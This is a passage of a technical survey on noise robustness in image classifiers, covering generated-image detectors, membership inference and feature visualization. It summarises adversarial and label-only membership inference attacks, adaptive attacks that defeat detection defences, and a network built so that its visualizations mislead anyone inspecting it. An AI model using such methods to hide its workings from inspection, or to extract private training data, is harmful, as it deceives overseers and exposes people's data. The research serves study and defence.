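### Mechanisms proposed for deep networks

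The simplest mechanism is the same as in the linear example. Training minimises a loss summed over only the training examples, so it affects the margins at random inputs only indirectly. For two classes, the usual loss on an example with margin m in favour of the correct class is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This loss falls as m grows, at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Training therefore raises small margins quickly and large ones very slowly.

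An experiment by Hein and colleagues supports this account. They compared networks' average confidence on test images and on smoothed noise, then trained new networks with an added penalty for confident answers on noise images and their worst nearby variants. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Confidence on noise with penalty | Test error without and with penalty |
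|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10.0% | 0.51%, 0.66% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10.0% | 3.53%, 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10.0% | 8.87%, 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1.0% | 31.97%, 32.24% |

Ordinary networks were less confident on noise than on real images in every case, but the gap was much narrower for colour photographs than for digits. The penalty reduced confidence on noise to chance level with little effect on test error. Classifiers that perform almost equally well on real images can therefore behave very differently on random ones, and the training examples do little to determine that behaviour. The experiment measured confidence, not label flips.

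Hein and colleagues raised the ordinary networks' low confidence on noise by letting an optimizer change each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets, although the images still did not visibly resemble the training data.

A second proposed mechanism is that the boundaries of a network's linear regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training, as Humayun and colleagues observed. This leaves the data in larger regions, where stronger noise can be added to an input before the slope changes. They also found that the slopes were steepest near the decision boundary. Such a network's scores change slowly around the data and sharply between classes.

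The main evidence that this matters for robustness is timing. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation began to resist adversarial examples after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images. In all the experiments, the density of regions around the data began its late fall before this resistance appeared. With batch normalisation, which weakens the fall, the resistance appeared much later or not at all. Humayun and colleagues argue that batch normalisation pulls region boundaries towards the training data.

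However, these tests used adversarial perturbations, not random noise, and batch normalisation changes much else about training. Density also fell around random inputs in the digit networks, so the mechanism doesn't clearly apply more to the data than to random inputs. The mechanism also isn't necessary, since a linear classifier has only one region and still flips its label far more often on static than on data. Humayun and colleagues offer no theory of why the movement happens or why it comes so late. Patel and Montúfar call such a theory an open problem even for shallow networks. They also note that the regions hardly change in networks whose weights barely move during training.

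The remaining mechanism concerns directions in which the training data never vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. This sum lies in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

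These leftover weights make the network sensitive to changes that carry no information about the class. If ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a fraction a of the hidden units are active, the slope in the perpendicular directions is at least √(aℓ/2d) with high probability. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of MNIST's 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. If the digits lay exactly in those 153 dimensions and half the hidden units were active, the slope would be at least 0.45. They also prove that moving along a single perpendicular direction can change the label of any input in the subspace, but only if the perpendicular dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units.

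In the linear example, leftover weights reduce the difference between training points and random inputs. Suppose w also has an untrained part of length 1, perpendicular to all the data. The training point keeps its margin of 3, but the standard deviation of the noise's effect rises from 1 to √2, so the flip rate there rises from 0.13% to 1.7%. For random inputs, the score and the noise's effect both grow by a factor of √2, so the flip rate stays at 25%. Leftover weights thus help to explain why adversarial examples exist near the data, but they don't explain why the data are more stable than random inputs.

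Smaller starting weights reduce the effect, as does weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. When Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on digits compressed to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the decision boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data subspace but barely changed its distance within the subspace. Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and it is not known whether the proof extends to curved data manifolds.

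### Large random inputs in ReLU networks

The linear example predicts that random inputs become robust if they are large enough. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks leads to the same conclusion. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, each of them convex. If we multiply an input by a growing number α, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. After that, every class score is a linear function of α. Unless two classes have the same slope, one class's lead over the others grows without limit, and its probability approaches 1.

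The theorem concerns confidence, but stability under noise follows from it. A ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions, so its slopes have a maximum. Noise of a given size can therefore change the margin only by a limited amount, while the margin grows with α. As α grows, the flip rate must approach zero for almost every starting image, including static. In a network without bias terms, such as the one Novak and colleagues used for their paths, multiplying the input by ten has exactly the same effect on the flip rate as dividing the noise by ten.

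Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform random images until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had values above the maximum, so the researchers clipped those values to it. Confidence still exceeded 95% for at least 98.7% of the clipped images on every dataset. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven eighths of the colour values to their maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with scattered darker specks. Hein and colleagues did not test whether adding noise to these images changes their labels.

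### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Ford and colleagues propose a link between errors on noisy inputs and adversarial examples, and in the linear example this link is exact. If noise of standard deviation σ flips the label with probability μ, the boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. A flip rate of 0.13% at σ = 1 therefore implies a distance of 3, which is also the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

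A standard result in probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, extends part of this to boundaries of any shape. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. This bound applies to typical noisy copies, but the clean image may be farther from any error.

For a 32 × 32 colour image and noise with σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 5.5. If the error rate is 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this limit to only 0.48.

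## Whether robustness to noise shows that an input is training-like

An input that is robust to noise is not necessarily a digit, even if digits are more robust than static. How likely it is to be a digit depends on how many unrelated inputs are also robust and on how common digits are among the candidates. Detectors based on robustness to noise separate real photographs from generated ones fairly well on several datasets, but for some generators and noise levels, the generated images are more robust than the real ones.

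### Premises and base rates

The argument from robustness to resemblance runs as follows.

1. Training-like inputs are usually robust to noise.
2. Most other inputs are not.
3. This input is robust.
4. Therefore this input is probably training-like.

Good evidence shows that moderate noise rarely changes the labels of real digits. The evidence that noise changes the labels of other inputs is weaker, and large random inputs can keep their labels too. Whether an input counts as robust depends on the measure, since a saturated softmax makes the Jacobian norm small for any confident answer. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that a robust input is training-like can be wrong when training-like inputs are rare among the candidates.

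Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let T mean that a candidate is training-like, here in the sense of a digit that another writer might plausibly produce, and let R mean that it is robust. Then

P(T | R) / P(not T | R) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | not T)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often digits pass the robustness test than other candidates do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of digits and 5% of other images keep their label in 100 noisy copies. The likelihood ratio is then 19, and the results for different sources of candidates are these:

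| Source of candidates (invented, except the last) | Share that are digits | Probability that a robust candidate is a digit |
|---|---|---|
| A folder of scans | 1 in 2 | 95% |
| Cropped pieces of documents | 1 in 100 | 16% |
| Assorted small images | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| All possible images, equally likely | below 1 in 10⁸⁴⁶ | below 1 in 10⁸⁴⁴ |

The same test is convincing for the folder of scans and worthless for images drawn at random from everything the format allows.

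### How a search changes the proportions

A search that draws candidates from a fixed source and keeps the robust ones does not change these figures. An optimizer instead alters each candidate until it passes. Suppose 100 runs of an optimizer all end at robust images, two of which are digits. Every final image passes, whether or not it is a digit, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1. The probability that a final image is a digit is 2%, the share of runs that end at digits. That share depends on the starting points, the update rule and the shape of the classifier, so the test's success on an ordinary folder of scans does not determine it.

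Requiring more robustness may not help. If a stricter test passes 1% of digits and 0.5% of the other images the search visits, the likelihood ratio for passing is only 2. If the search finds an image more robust than any real digit, that robustness is evidence that the image is not a digit. This can easily happen with a linear classifier, because moving an input along the weight vector increases its margin without limit. If real members of a class have margins near 3, the search can still reach an input with a margin of 30, which is not a better example of the class.

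Most of the available experiments use inputs that were not selected for robustness. They help estimate the likelihood ratio for ordinary candidates, but they cannot show what an optimizer would find.

### Real and generated photographs

The largest body of evidence comes from attempts to detect AI-generated images. *RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) presents a detector that uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. DINOv2 converts each image into a vector called an embedding.

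1. Compute the embedding f(x) of the image.
2. Add slight Gaussian noise λδ, where λ sets the strength, and compute the embedding of the noisy copy.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
4. Call the image generated if the similarity is below a threshold, typically one that about 95% of real images exceed.

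The detector needs no generated images for training, and real images are enough to set its threshold. He and colleagues explain the detector as a comparison of gradient norms. They average the similarity over many noise draws and use Stein's lemma to write the gradient of this average as the mean of the noise multiplied by the similarity, divided by λ². They argue that this gradient has a larger norm for generated images.

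That explanation needs a correction. For a given image, the similarity has its maximum, 1, at zero noise, so its slope there is zero. Draws of δ and −δ then lower the similarity by nearly the same amount and almost cancel in the average. For small noise, the score depends on the Jacobian J of the embedding instead. The noise moves the embedding by about λJδ, and only the part of this movement perpendicular to f(x) changes its direction. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the average drop in similarity is

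1 − E[similarity] ≈ λ²‖J⊥(x)‖² / (2‖f(x)‖²)

where J⊥ is the Jacobian without its component along f(x). RIGID therefore compares Jacobian norms relative to the length of the embedding. No class probabilities enter the formula, so softmax saturation does not affect the score.

He and colleagues tested RIGID on ImageNet photographs against nine generators and on bedroom photographs against seven, with 100,000 images from each generator. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real image scores as more robust than a randomly chosen generated one, so guessing gives 50%. RIGID averaged 86.7% on ImageNet and 87.7% on bedrooms, while AEROBLADE, an earlier method that also needed no training, averaged about 59% on both. Among the ImageNet generators, RIGID did best on BigGAN (93.9%) and worst on DiT (72.1%). He and colleagues note that high-quality images such as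 DiT's are hard for detectors of this kind.

An AUROC of 86.7% can still give a small likelihood ratio. If the robustness scores of real and generated images follow normal distributions with equal spread, this AUROC puts their means about 1.57 standard deviations apart. A threshold that 95% of real images pass would then also let through 53% of generated ones, so the likelihood ratio for an image that passes is only 1.8. If half the candidates are real, a candidate that passes has a 64% probability of being real. A stricter threshold would raise the ratio but reject more real images.

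Generated images are also much closer to photographs than static is. A person would accept many of them as new photographs, so a method that separates them from photographs may be detecting fine traces of the generator rather than differences in content. *RIGID* includes heat maps in which the sensitive areas of poorly generated images coincide with visible flaws, but the scores alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

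Perturbing the model instead of the image gives a similar result. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) adds noise to DINOv2's weights and finds that the embeddings of natural images usually move less than those of generated ones. The method's performance correlates strongly with a standard measure of how much a generator's images differ, as a group, from real ones. This supports a link between sensitivity and unfamiliarity, although a generator that leaves strong traces in its images would also score as more different on that measure.

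### Faces, blur and supervised networks

*Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (Tsai, Ko and colleagues, 2024) applied RIGID to 16 sets of generated or edited faces. RIGID's AUROC averaged 73.5% but was below chance on three sets: 44.6% for Midjourney 6, 41.6% for Collaborative Diffusion and 28.7% for HeyGen. In these sets, the generated faces tended to be more robust than the real ones.

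Replacing the noise with a slight Gaussian blur raised the average on faces to 86.7%. On GenImage, a collection of general images from eight generators, the same change lowered the average from 81.2% to 53.9%. Robustness in these experiments therefore depended on the perturbation, and an image can resist noise while changing a lot under blur. Tsai and colleagues combined the two perturbations in a detector called MINDER, which classifies an image as real if either one moves its embedding only slightly. MINDER scored 85.3% on faces and 78.6% on general images.

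A control experiment by Tsai and colleagues shows that a robustness score can simply measure how much fine detail an image has. Blur removes fine detail, so it changes a detailed image more than a smooth one. Tsai and colleagues left out the neural network and scored each image by the total change in its pixels under blur. This reached 98.6% on Collaborative Diffusion faces, slightly better than the 97.0% from DINOv2's embeddings. The network does help on other images, such as faces from StyleGAN2, where the pixel change alone gave 47.7% and the embeddings gave 93.3%.

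The results also depend on how the network was trained. With Gaussian noise on images from two GenImage generators, the large version of DINOv2 reached 92.6%. A vision transformer trained only on class labels reached 68.0%, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, reached 59.0%. He and colleagues also found a much weaker effect in ResNet-50, an ordinary supervised classifier, than in DINOv2. The detectors therefore provide limited evidence about classifiers, because the strongest results come from networks that never learned to assign labels, and those results concern how far the embedding moves, not whether the label changes.

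### When generated images are the more robust ones

Later work disagrees about how general the difference is. *RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it universal and reports that its detector outperforms more than ten others. But the detector learns its own perturbations, and its training loss penalises it unless real images stay more similar after perturbation than generated ones do, by a set amount. It also uses separate cues from image content and pixel residue. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the effect of random noise.

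Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let G(x) = ‖J(x)‖² be an image's sensitivity, B an upper limit on G, and Δ the average of G over slightly noisy copies of the generator's training images minus its average over real images. Let M be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generator's distribution from the distribution of those noisy copies, which is zero only if the two are identical. For small noise of typical length ε in n dimensions, they prove that generated images move more than real ones, in mean squared distance, by at least about

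(ε²/n)(Δ − B√(M/2))

The bound is positive only if M is below 2(Δ/B)². If Δ is a tenth of B, M must be below 0.02, so the generator must produce almost only noisy copies of its training images. The argument that Δ stays above a fixed positive value for all small amounts of copying noise is also doubtful. As that noise shrinks, the copies approach the training images, which should be about as sensitive on average as other real images. The theorem does not explain why a generator that makes new images should make sensitive ones.

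An audit found clear exceptions. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, compared 800 ImageNet photographs with 100 images from each of seven generators. They used a smaller DINOv2 model than the one behind the 92.6% result and varied the standard deviation σ of the noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The average similarities for four of the image sources were these:

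| Images | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.9952 | 0.9465 | 0.3889 |
| BigGAN | 0.9623 | 0.8109 | 0.4184 |
| Midjourney | 0.9883 | 0.9375 | 0.4991 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9948 | 0.9568 | 0.6500 |

At the weakest noise, real photographs were the most robust, though barely more so than Stable Diffusion images. At σ = 0.05, images from Stable Diffusion and the related generator Wukong were more robust than photographs, with AUROCs of 40.5% and 44.4%. At σ = 0.3, images from six of the seven generators were more robust than photographs, and the AUROC for Stable Diffusion fell to 14.9%. Only the photographs had originally been JPEG files, but re-encoding every image as JPEG did not remove the reversal at σ = 0.05.

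Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's decoder produces locally smooth images, whose embeddings change less than those of real photographs once the noise exceeds what a camera sensor normally adds. They say this explanation is consistent with their measurements but unproven. If they are right, a search for robustness to strong noise in this embedding would tend to find smooth images before real photographs. He et al. had reported that RIGID is not sensitive to the noise level, but that does not hold for every generator.

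*Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RIGID on about 278,000 real images and as many generated ones, from 4,803 generators. Its AUROC was 63.8% overall, with 88.9% for diffusion models that work directly on pixels but only 59.3% for those that work on a compressed version of the image, such as Stable Diffusion.

Huang and colleagues reached a much higher AUROC, 89.1%, on the same images by using defocus blur and measuring the embedding in a middle layer of CLIP. They chose the layer using labelled real and generated images. Most of the improvement disappeared when they replaced the blur with Gaussian noise, which gave 71.8%. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) tests a detector, *WaRPAD*, on 23 generators. WaRPAD perturbs fine detail in separate patches of the image rather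 than adding uniform noise. Resistance to selected changes in fine detail seems to identify photographs more reliably than resistance to random noise, which is what a smoothed score rewards.

### Whether an example was in the training set

Membership inference uses robustness to identify actual training examples. The attacker has an example, such as a medical scan, and wants to know whether a classifier was trained on it. In 2021, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacker can find out without seeing the classifier's probabilities. The attacker queries the classifier with altered copies of the example, such as shifted, rotated or noisy ones, and guesses that the example was in the training set if the label usually stays the same. A related version estimates the example's distance to the decision boundary. To decide how robust an example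 must be to count as a training example, the attacker can train a similar classifier whose training examples are known.

These attacks performed about as well as attacks that use the classifier's confidence, so hiding the confidence gives little protection. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found two effective defences: strong regularisation, which discourages large weights, and differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the classifier.

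The linear example shows why repeated queries help. With noise of standard deviation 1, a memorised image of static with a margin of 3 has a 98.7% chance of keeping its label through ten draws. For new static, the probability of keeping its label through k draws is about 2/(k + 1), which is 18% for ten draws. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5. For 100 draws, the probabilities are 87% and 2%, and the ratio rises to about 44.

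In that example, robustness identifies memorised images that resemble no class. A classifier that generalises well, however, may give new digits margins as large as those of its training digits. Robustness would then separate digits from static but would be little help in identifying which digits the classifier had learned from. We therefore cannot judge whether robust inputs look typical by whether robustness succeeds at membership inference.

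### Adversarial images under noise

Noise can also help tell natural images from adversarial ones. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet until their accuracy was zero, then perturbed the attacked images before classifying them. Well-chosen perturbations restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 (93.6% on clean images) and about 70% on ImageNet (76.1% on clean images). Gaussian noise, uniform noise and several kinds of compression gave similar results at similar strengths. The class probability had steeper gradients and stronger curvature around these adversarial images than around natural ones, which helps explain why the adversarial images' labels were unstable.

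Two detection methods from 2019 use this instability. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann add noise to an image and record how the gap between the winning class score and each other score changes. In an adversarial image, noise tends to raise the correct class's score relative to the wrong one's, so the average change is larger than for natural images and can reveal the original label. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, by Hu and colleagues, combines a noise test with a test of how many steps an adversarial attack needs to change the label. Natural images are stable under random noise but lie close to a decision boundary in the direction an attack would take. An adversarial image deep enough in the wrong class to resist noise should therefore need unusually many attack steps to change its label.

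Both methods worked against attackers who ignored them, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got past both in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* with attacks designed to account for each test. Dziedzic and Krishnan report the same weakness in defences that add noise only after training. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise only slightly reduced their classifier's accuracy on clean images, to 92.5%. An attack designed to survive a different kind of noise reduced this to 23.8% after one round of adaptation, and an attack with unlimited rounds reduced it to zero.

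The attacker has raised P(R | not T), the probability that an input is robust to noise when it doesn't resemble the training data. Noise still helps identify ordinary adversarial images because their makers stopped soon after crossing the decision boundary. Once the attacker also optimizes for survival under noise, a wrong label can be as stable as a right one. The defences that held up better in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments added noise throughout the network both during and after training, which changed the classifier as well as the test.

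### A proposal with the opposite sign

A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes that a network is more sensitive to small changes in familiar inputs than in unfamiliar ones. The method is to change an input slightly and measure the cosine similarity between the network's internal activations before and after. The post treats a larger drop in similarity as a sign that the input resembles the training data. The reasoning is that a network discards information that doesn't matter for its task, so training should spread familiar inputs out in activation space and leave unfamiliar inputs in "pinched" regions, where a small change has little effect.

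This does not directly contradict the claim that familiar inputs keep their labels, because a photograph's activations could move a long way without changing its label if its margin is large. But RIGID and its successors also compare internal vectors, using cosine similarity, and they usually find the opposite. The difference between measuring labels and measuring activations therefore explains only part of the conflict.

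The result may depend on which layer the activations come from. The author used the third-last convolutional stage and argued that the choice was unimportant. In Zhou and Wang's audit, changing the layer sometimes reversed the result. At σ = 0.05, the AUROC for images from the generator VQDM was 83.1% in the last layer of DINOv2 and 48.0% in a middle layer. But for Midjourney, the middle layer was better, at 84.1% compared with 58.9%. Huang and colleagues found the widest gap between real and generated images in a middle layer of CLIP, with real images more robust. Using a middle layer therefore does not by itself favour the post's conclusion, though none of these measurements used a convolutional network like the author's.

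A more plausible explanation is that the result depends on the kind of unfamiliar input tested. The author compared photographs with photographs scribbled on in an image editor. The scribbles could have lowered the score by covering texture with strokes of uniform colour. Stable Diffusion images, which may also be smoother than photographs, moved less under moderate noise too. The scribbles' strong colours and edges could also lower the score by making the activations larger overall. The drop in cosine similarity is inversely proportional to the squared length of the activation vector, so the same absolute movement would then cause a smaller drop. Neither effect would apply to every unfamiliar image.

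The argument about pinched regions is also incomplete. A classifier has to separate trucks from lizards and ignore differences between trucks, so training can expand some directions around familiar images and compress others. Wang and colleagues start from the compression and reach the opposite conclusion, that networks should be less sensitive near familiar images. Neither argument establishes how a network responds to random noise, because most of that noise lies in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Novak and colleagues' results on digits also suggest that networks are less sensitive near familiar inputs.

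The evidence for the proposal is thin. One reader found it hard to judge the method from four images and said the difference between the first two seemed small. The reader also asked why a network could not change quickly in some parts of the training distribution and slowly in others. In reply, the author repeated the argument about discarded information, invited readers to run the code on their own images, and mentioned that someone else had replicated the method in language models. A better test would compare the scores of thousands of photographs with those of several kinds of altered image of similar smoothness and contrast, and repeat this across layers and noise levels.

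The uncertainty about the sign is a particular problem for the post, which aims to recognise familiar inputs from the weights alone. Zhou and Wang recommend checking the direction of every score on each family of generators before using it, which requires images of known origin. Someone who has only the classifier has no such images, and so cannot tell whether to search for the inputs that move least or the ones that move most.

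## Searching for inputs whose classification survives noise

A search can favour inputs that keep their classification under noise, without changing the classifier. Gaussian noise alone does little to make the results resemble the training data. Random shifts and rotations help more, and the pictures become recognisable when the search also builds the image from coarse and fine layers. But the same technique can make a wrong label more stable than the right label of a real photograph. So a classification that survives a chosen set of changes doesn't show that the input resembles the training data.

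### The smoothed score and its gradient

For a quantity f(x), such as the class score for 7, and Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ at each pixel, the smoothed score is

s(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

Its gradient follows in three steps.

1. Write the noisy copy as u = x + δ. The average is then an integral over all possible images u, s(x) = ∫ f(u) g(u − x) du, where g is the probability density of the noise, proportional to exp(−‖u − x‖²/2σ²).
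2. The input x appears only in g, and the derivative of g(u − x) with respect to x is g(u − x)(u − x)/σ².
3. Since u − x is the noise δ, the integral is again an average over the noise:

∇s(x) = E[f(x + δ) δ] / σ²

The gradient is therefore an average of noise images, each weighted by the score it produced. Following it moves x in the direction of noise that raises the score. The formula doesn't use the derivative of f, so it also works when f is 1 if the classifier assigns the label 7 and 0 otherwise. In that case, s(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label 7.

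If f has a gradient, ∇s(x) also equals E[∇f(x + δ)], the average gradient at the noisy copies. Estimating it this way requires access to the network's weights but takes far fewer samples. For a linear score in d dimensions, one backpropagated gradient is exact, but averaging n weighted noise images gives a mean squared error of (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient, even after subtracting f(x) from each score to reduce the variance. For a digit with 784 pixels, 785 noise images give a root-mean-square error about as large as the gradient, and reducing the error to a tenth of that takes about 78,500 images.

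The search repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise images and add each one to the current image x.
2. Compute the gradient of f at every noisy copy and average the results. If only scores are available, average the noise images weighted by their scores and divide by σ².
3. Move x a small step along the average and clip any pixel that leaves the permitted range.
4. Stop when the label survives in a chosen share of fresh noisy copies.

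The search differs from plain gradient ascent only in the averaging. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for attacking and defending classifiers, describes a tool that averages predictions and gradients over random transformations of the input, and another that estimates gradients from predictions alone.

### Why the search does not stop near the data

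In the linear example, where w·x is positive for the first class, the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the first label is

s(x) = Φ(w·x/σ)

The probability that the classification survives the noise rises with w·x but never reaches 1. At σ = 1, it is 99.87% for a training point with a margin of 3 and 99.99997% at a margin of 5. At a margin of 30, it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸. The gradient gets shorter but always points along w, away from the boundary, so the search doesn't stop at the training data's usual margin.

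Stronger noise makes this worse. For the label to survive 99.87% of the time, the margin has to be 3σ. With σ = 10, the search has to reach a margin of 30, ten times the training point's margin.

The search also moves in the same direction, w, at every noise level. If it starts from static with 3,072 values and a length of about 55, it typically has to move only about 3 units, or about an eighteenth of that length, to match the training point's stability. The result passes the noise test but still looks like static.

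Deep networks are nonlinear, and their smoothed scores can have peaks. But when Hein and colleagues' theorem applies, the smoothed probability of one class approaches 1 as the input is scaled up, so no finite input maximizes it.

A high smoothed probability p at one input guarantees that the smoothed probability stays above one half at every input within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then σ = 0.3 and p = 99.87% give a distance of 0.9. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image by 1, so the guarantee covers very little of the space around the image.

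### Pixel limits, priors and starting points

Limiting pixel values gives the linear search a maximum, but that maximum doesn't look like a natural image. Pixels with positive weights end up white and those with negative weights end up black, including pixels at the edge of the frame that are black in every training digit. If training never changed the weights there, as in the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, the optimum has random speckle at the edges.

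An image prior is a preference for some images over others regardless of class. The simplest one penalises large pixel values. Maximising w·x − ‖x‖²/2c gives x = cw, so the search now stops at the same image wherever it started. But the margin of that image is c, which the experimenter chose, and the image is just the weights scaled by c.

The ideal prior would be log p(x), the log probability of the image under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, adding it to the log probability of class k given x gives log p(x | k) plus a constant, so the search would look for the most probable images of the class. But someone who has only the classifier doesn't know p(x) and has to use a general assumption about images or a model trained on other data instead.

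The starting point matters because, without a prior, the search changes the image only as much as necessary. If the search starts from static, the result is still static, and if it starts from a photograph, the result is the same photograph with a small perturbation.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization uses optimization to find images that strongly activate part of a network, such as an internal unit or a class score. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied it to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. When they optimized without constraints, they got images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, which they consider closely related to adversarial examples. They think layers that skip or pool positions are part of the cause, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

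They suppressed the patterns by randomly transforming the image before each of 2,560 optimization steps. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The gradient after one random transformation is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all of them. Over many steps, the search therefore increases a smoothed score, averaged over random shifts, rotations and changes of scale instead of Gaussian noise.

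The linear case suggests why shifts help more than noise. Noise leaves a linear score unchanged on average, but averaging over shifts of x is the same as averaging shifted copies of w, which blurs the weights. Averaging over the 33 positions from −16 to 16 reduces alternating one-pixel stripes to 1/33 of their strength but hardly changes a broad patch. However, a deep network can respond to a fine texture wherever it appears, so shifts don't remove all fine detail.

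Olah and colleagues also had the optimizer represent the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled to have equal energy in natural images, and removed the usual correlations between colours. This changes the direction of steepest ascent and which optimum the search reaches, but doesn't move the optima. They found that it produced better images faster, and that adding random transformations improved them further, although they warn that a fair comparison is difficult. They also got better images by maximising class scores than by maximising probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is to lower the scores of the other classes.

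Models trained on real images make the strongest priors and give the most photorealistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. They also note that optimization usually finds one extreme example, which won't show the range of a class such as dogs, where some images are close-ups of faces and others are full profiles. Optimizing several images together, with a term that rewards differences between them, gives more variety but sometimes makes them differ in unnatural ways.

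### Doubts about what the pictures show

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes these images the way it processes photographs. They produced an image for each class score of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

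The similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat were no more like those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph would be. An image can therefore get the right class score even though the network processes it differently from natural images, and even when the search used random transformations. The test covered one network and one visualization method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that passing it would not be enough to make a method trustworthy.

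They also trained a small classifier to distinguish visualizations from photographs, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. By this measure, the visualizations are not plausible new samples from the training distribution, even if they show typical features of a class.

Geirhos and colleagues used the small classifier to build a network that misleads anyone who inspects it in this way. One unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. After they changed the visualizations of all the class scores, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made 512 units produce nearly identical visualizations without changing its accuracy. An owner could do something similar to hide the training data from this kind of search.

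The paper's theoretical result is broader. For neural networks in general, knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum, and its values there, is not enough to guarantee a correct prediction of even whether its value at some other input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee becomes possible if the function is known to change slowly enough. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualizations of ordinary networks are uninformative. But it is consistent with the linear example, where the optimum over all permitted images gives little information about where the data are.

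### Optimizing many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained much more natural pictures from networks not trained to generate images. They mostly used CLIP, which converts images and captions into vectors that can be compared. Their search maximises the cosine similarity between the image's vector and a description's vector.

They represent a 224 × 224 image as a sum of 224 layers, with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

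I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ))

Here Pᵣ is an r × r colour image, resizing enlarges it to full size, and the tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the layers together, which means adjusting about 11.3 million numbers to produce an image with 150,528 values.

The finest layer can produce any image by itself, so this representation excludes essentially nothing, but it changes how fast different patterns grow. The gradient for a value in a coarse layer is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it affects, so consistent changes over a wide area add up while fine patterns cancel. If we enlarge the layers by repeating pixels, one step changes the overall brightness roughly 2,000 times as much as it changes a single-pixel checkerboard whose gradient is equally strong at each pixel. A short search therefore sets the broad layout before fine patterns can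 dominate. Olah and colleagues' wave representation makes the same kind of change. Fort and Whitaker say there is still no complete theory of why their method avoids adversarial patterns.

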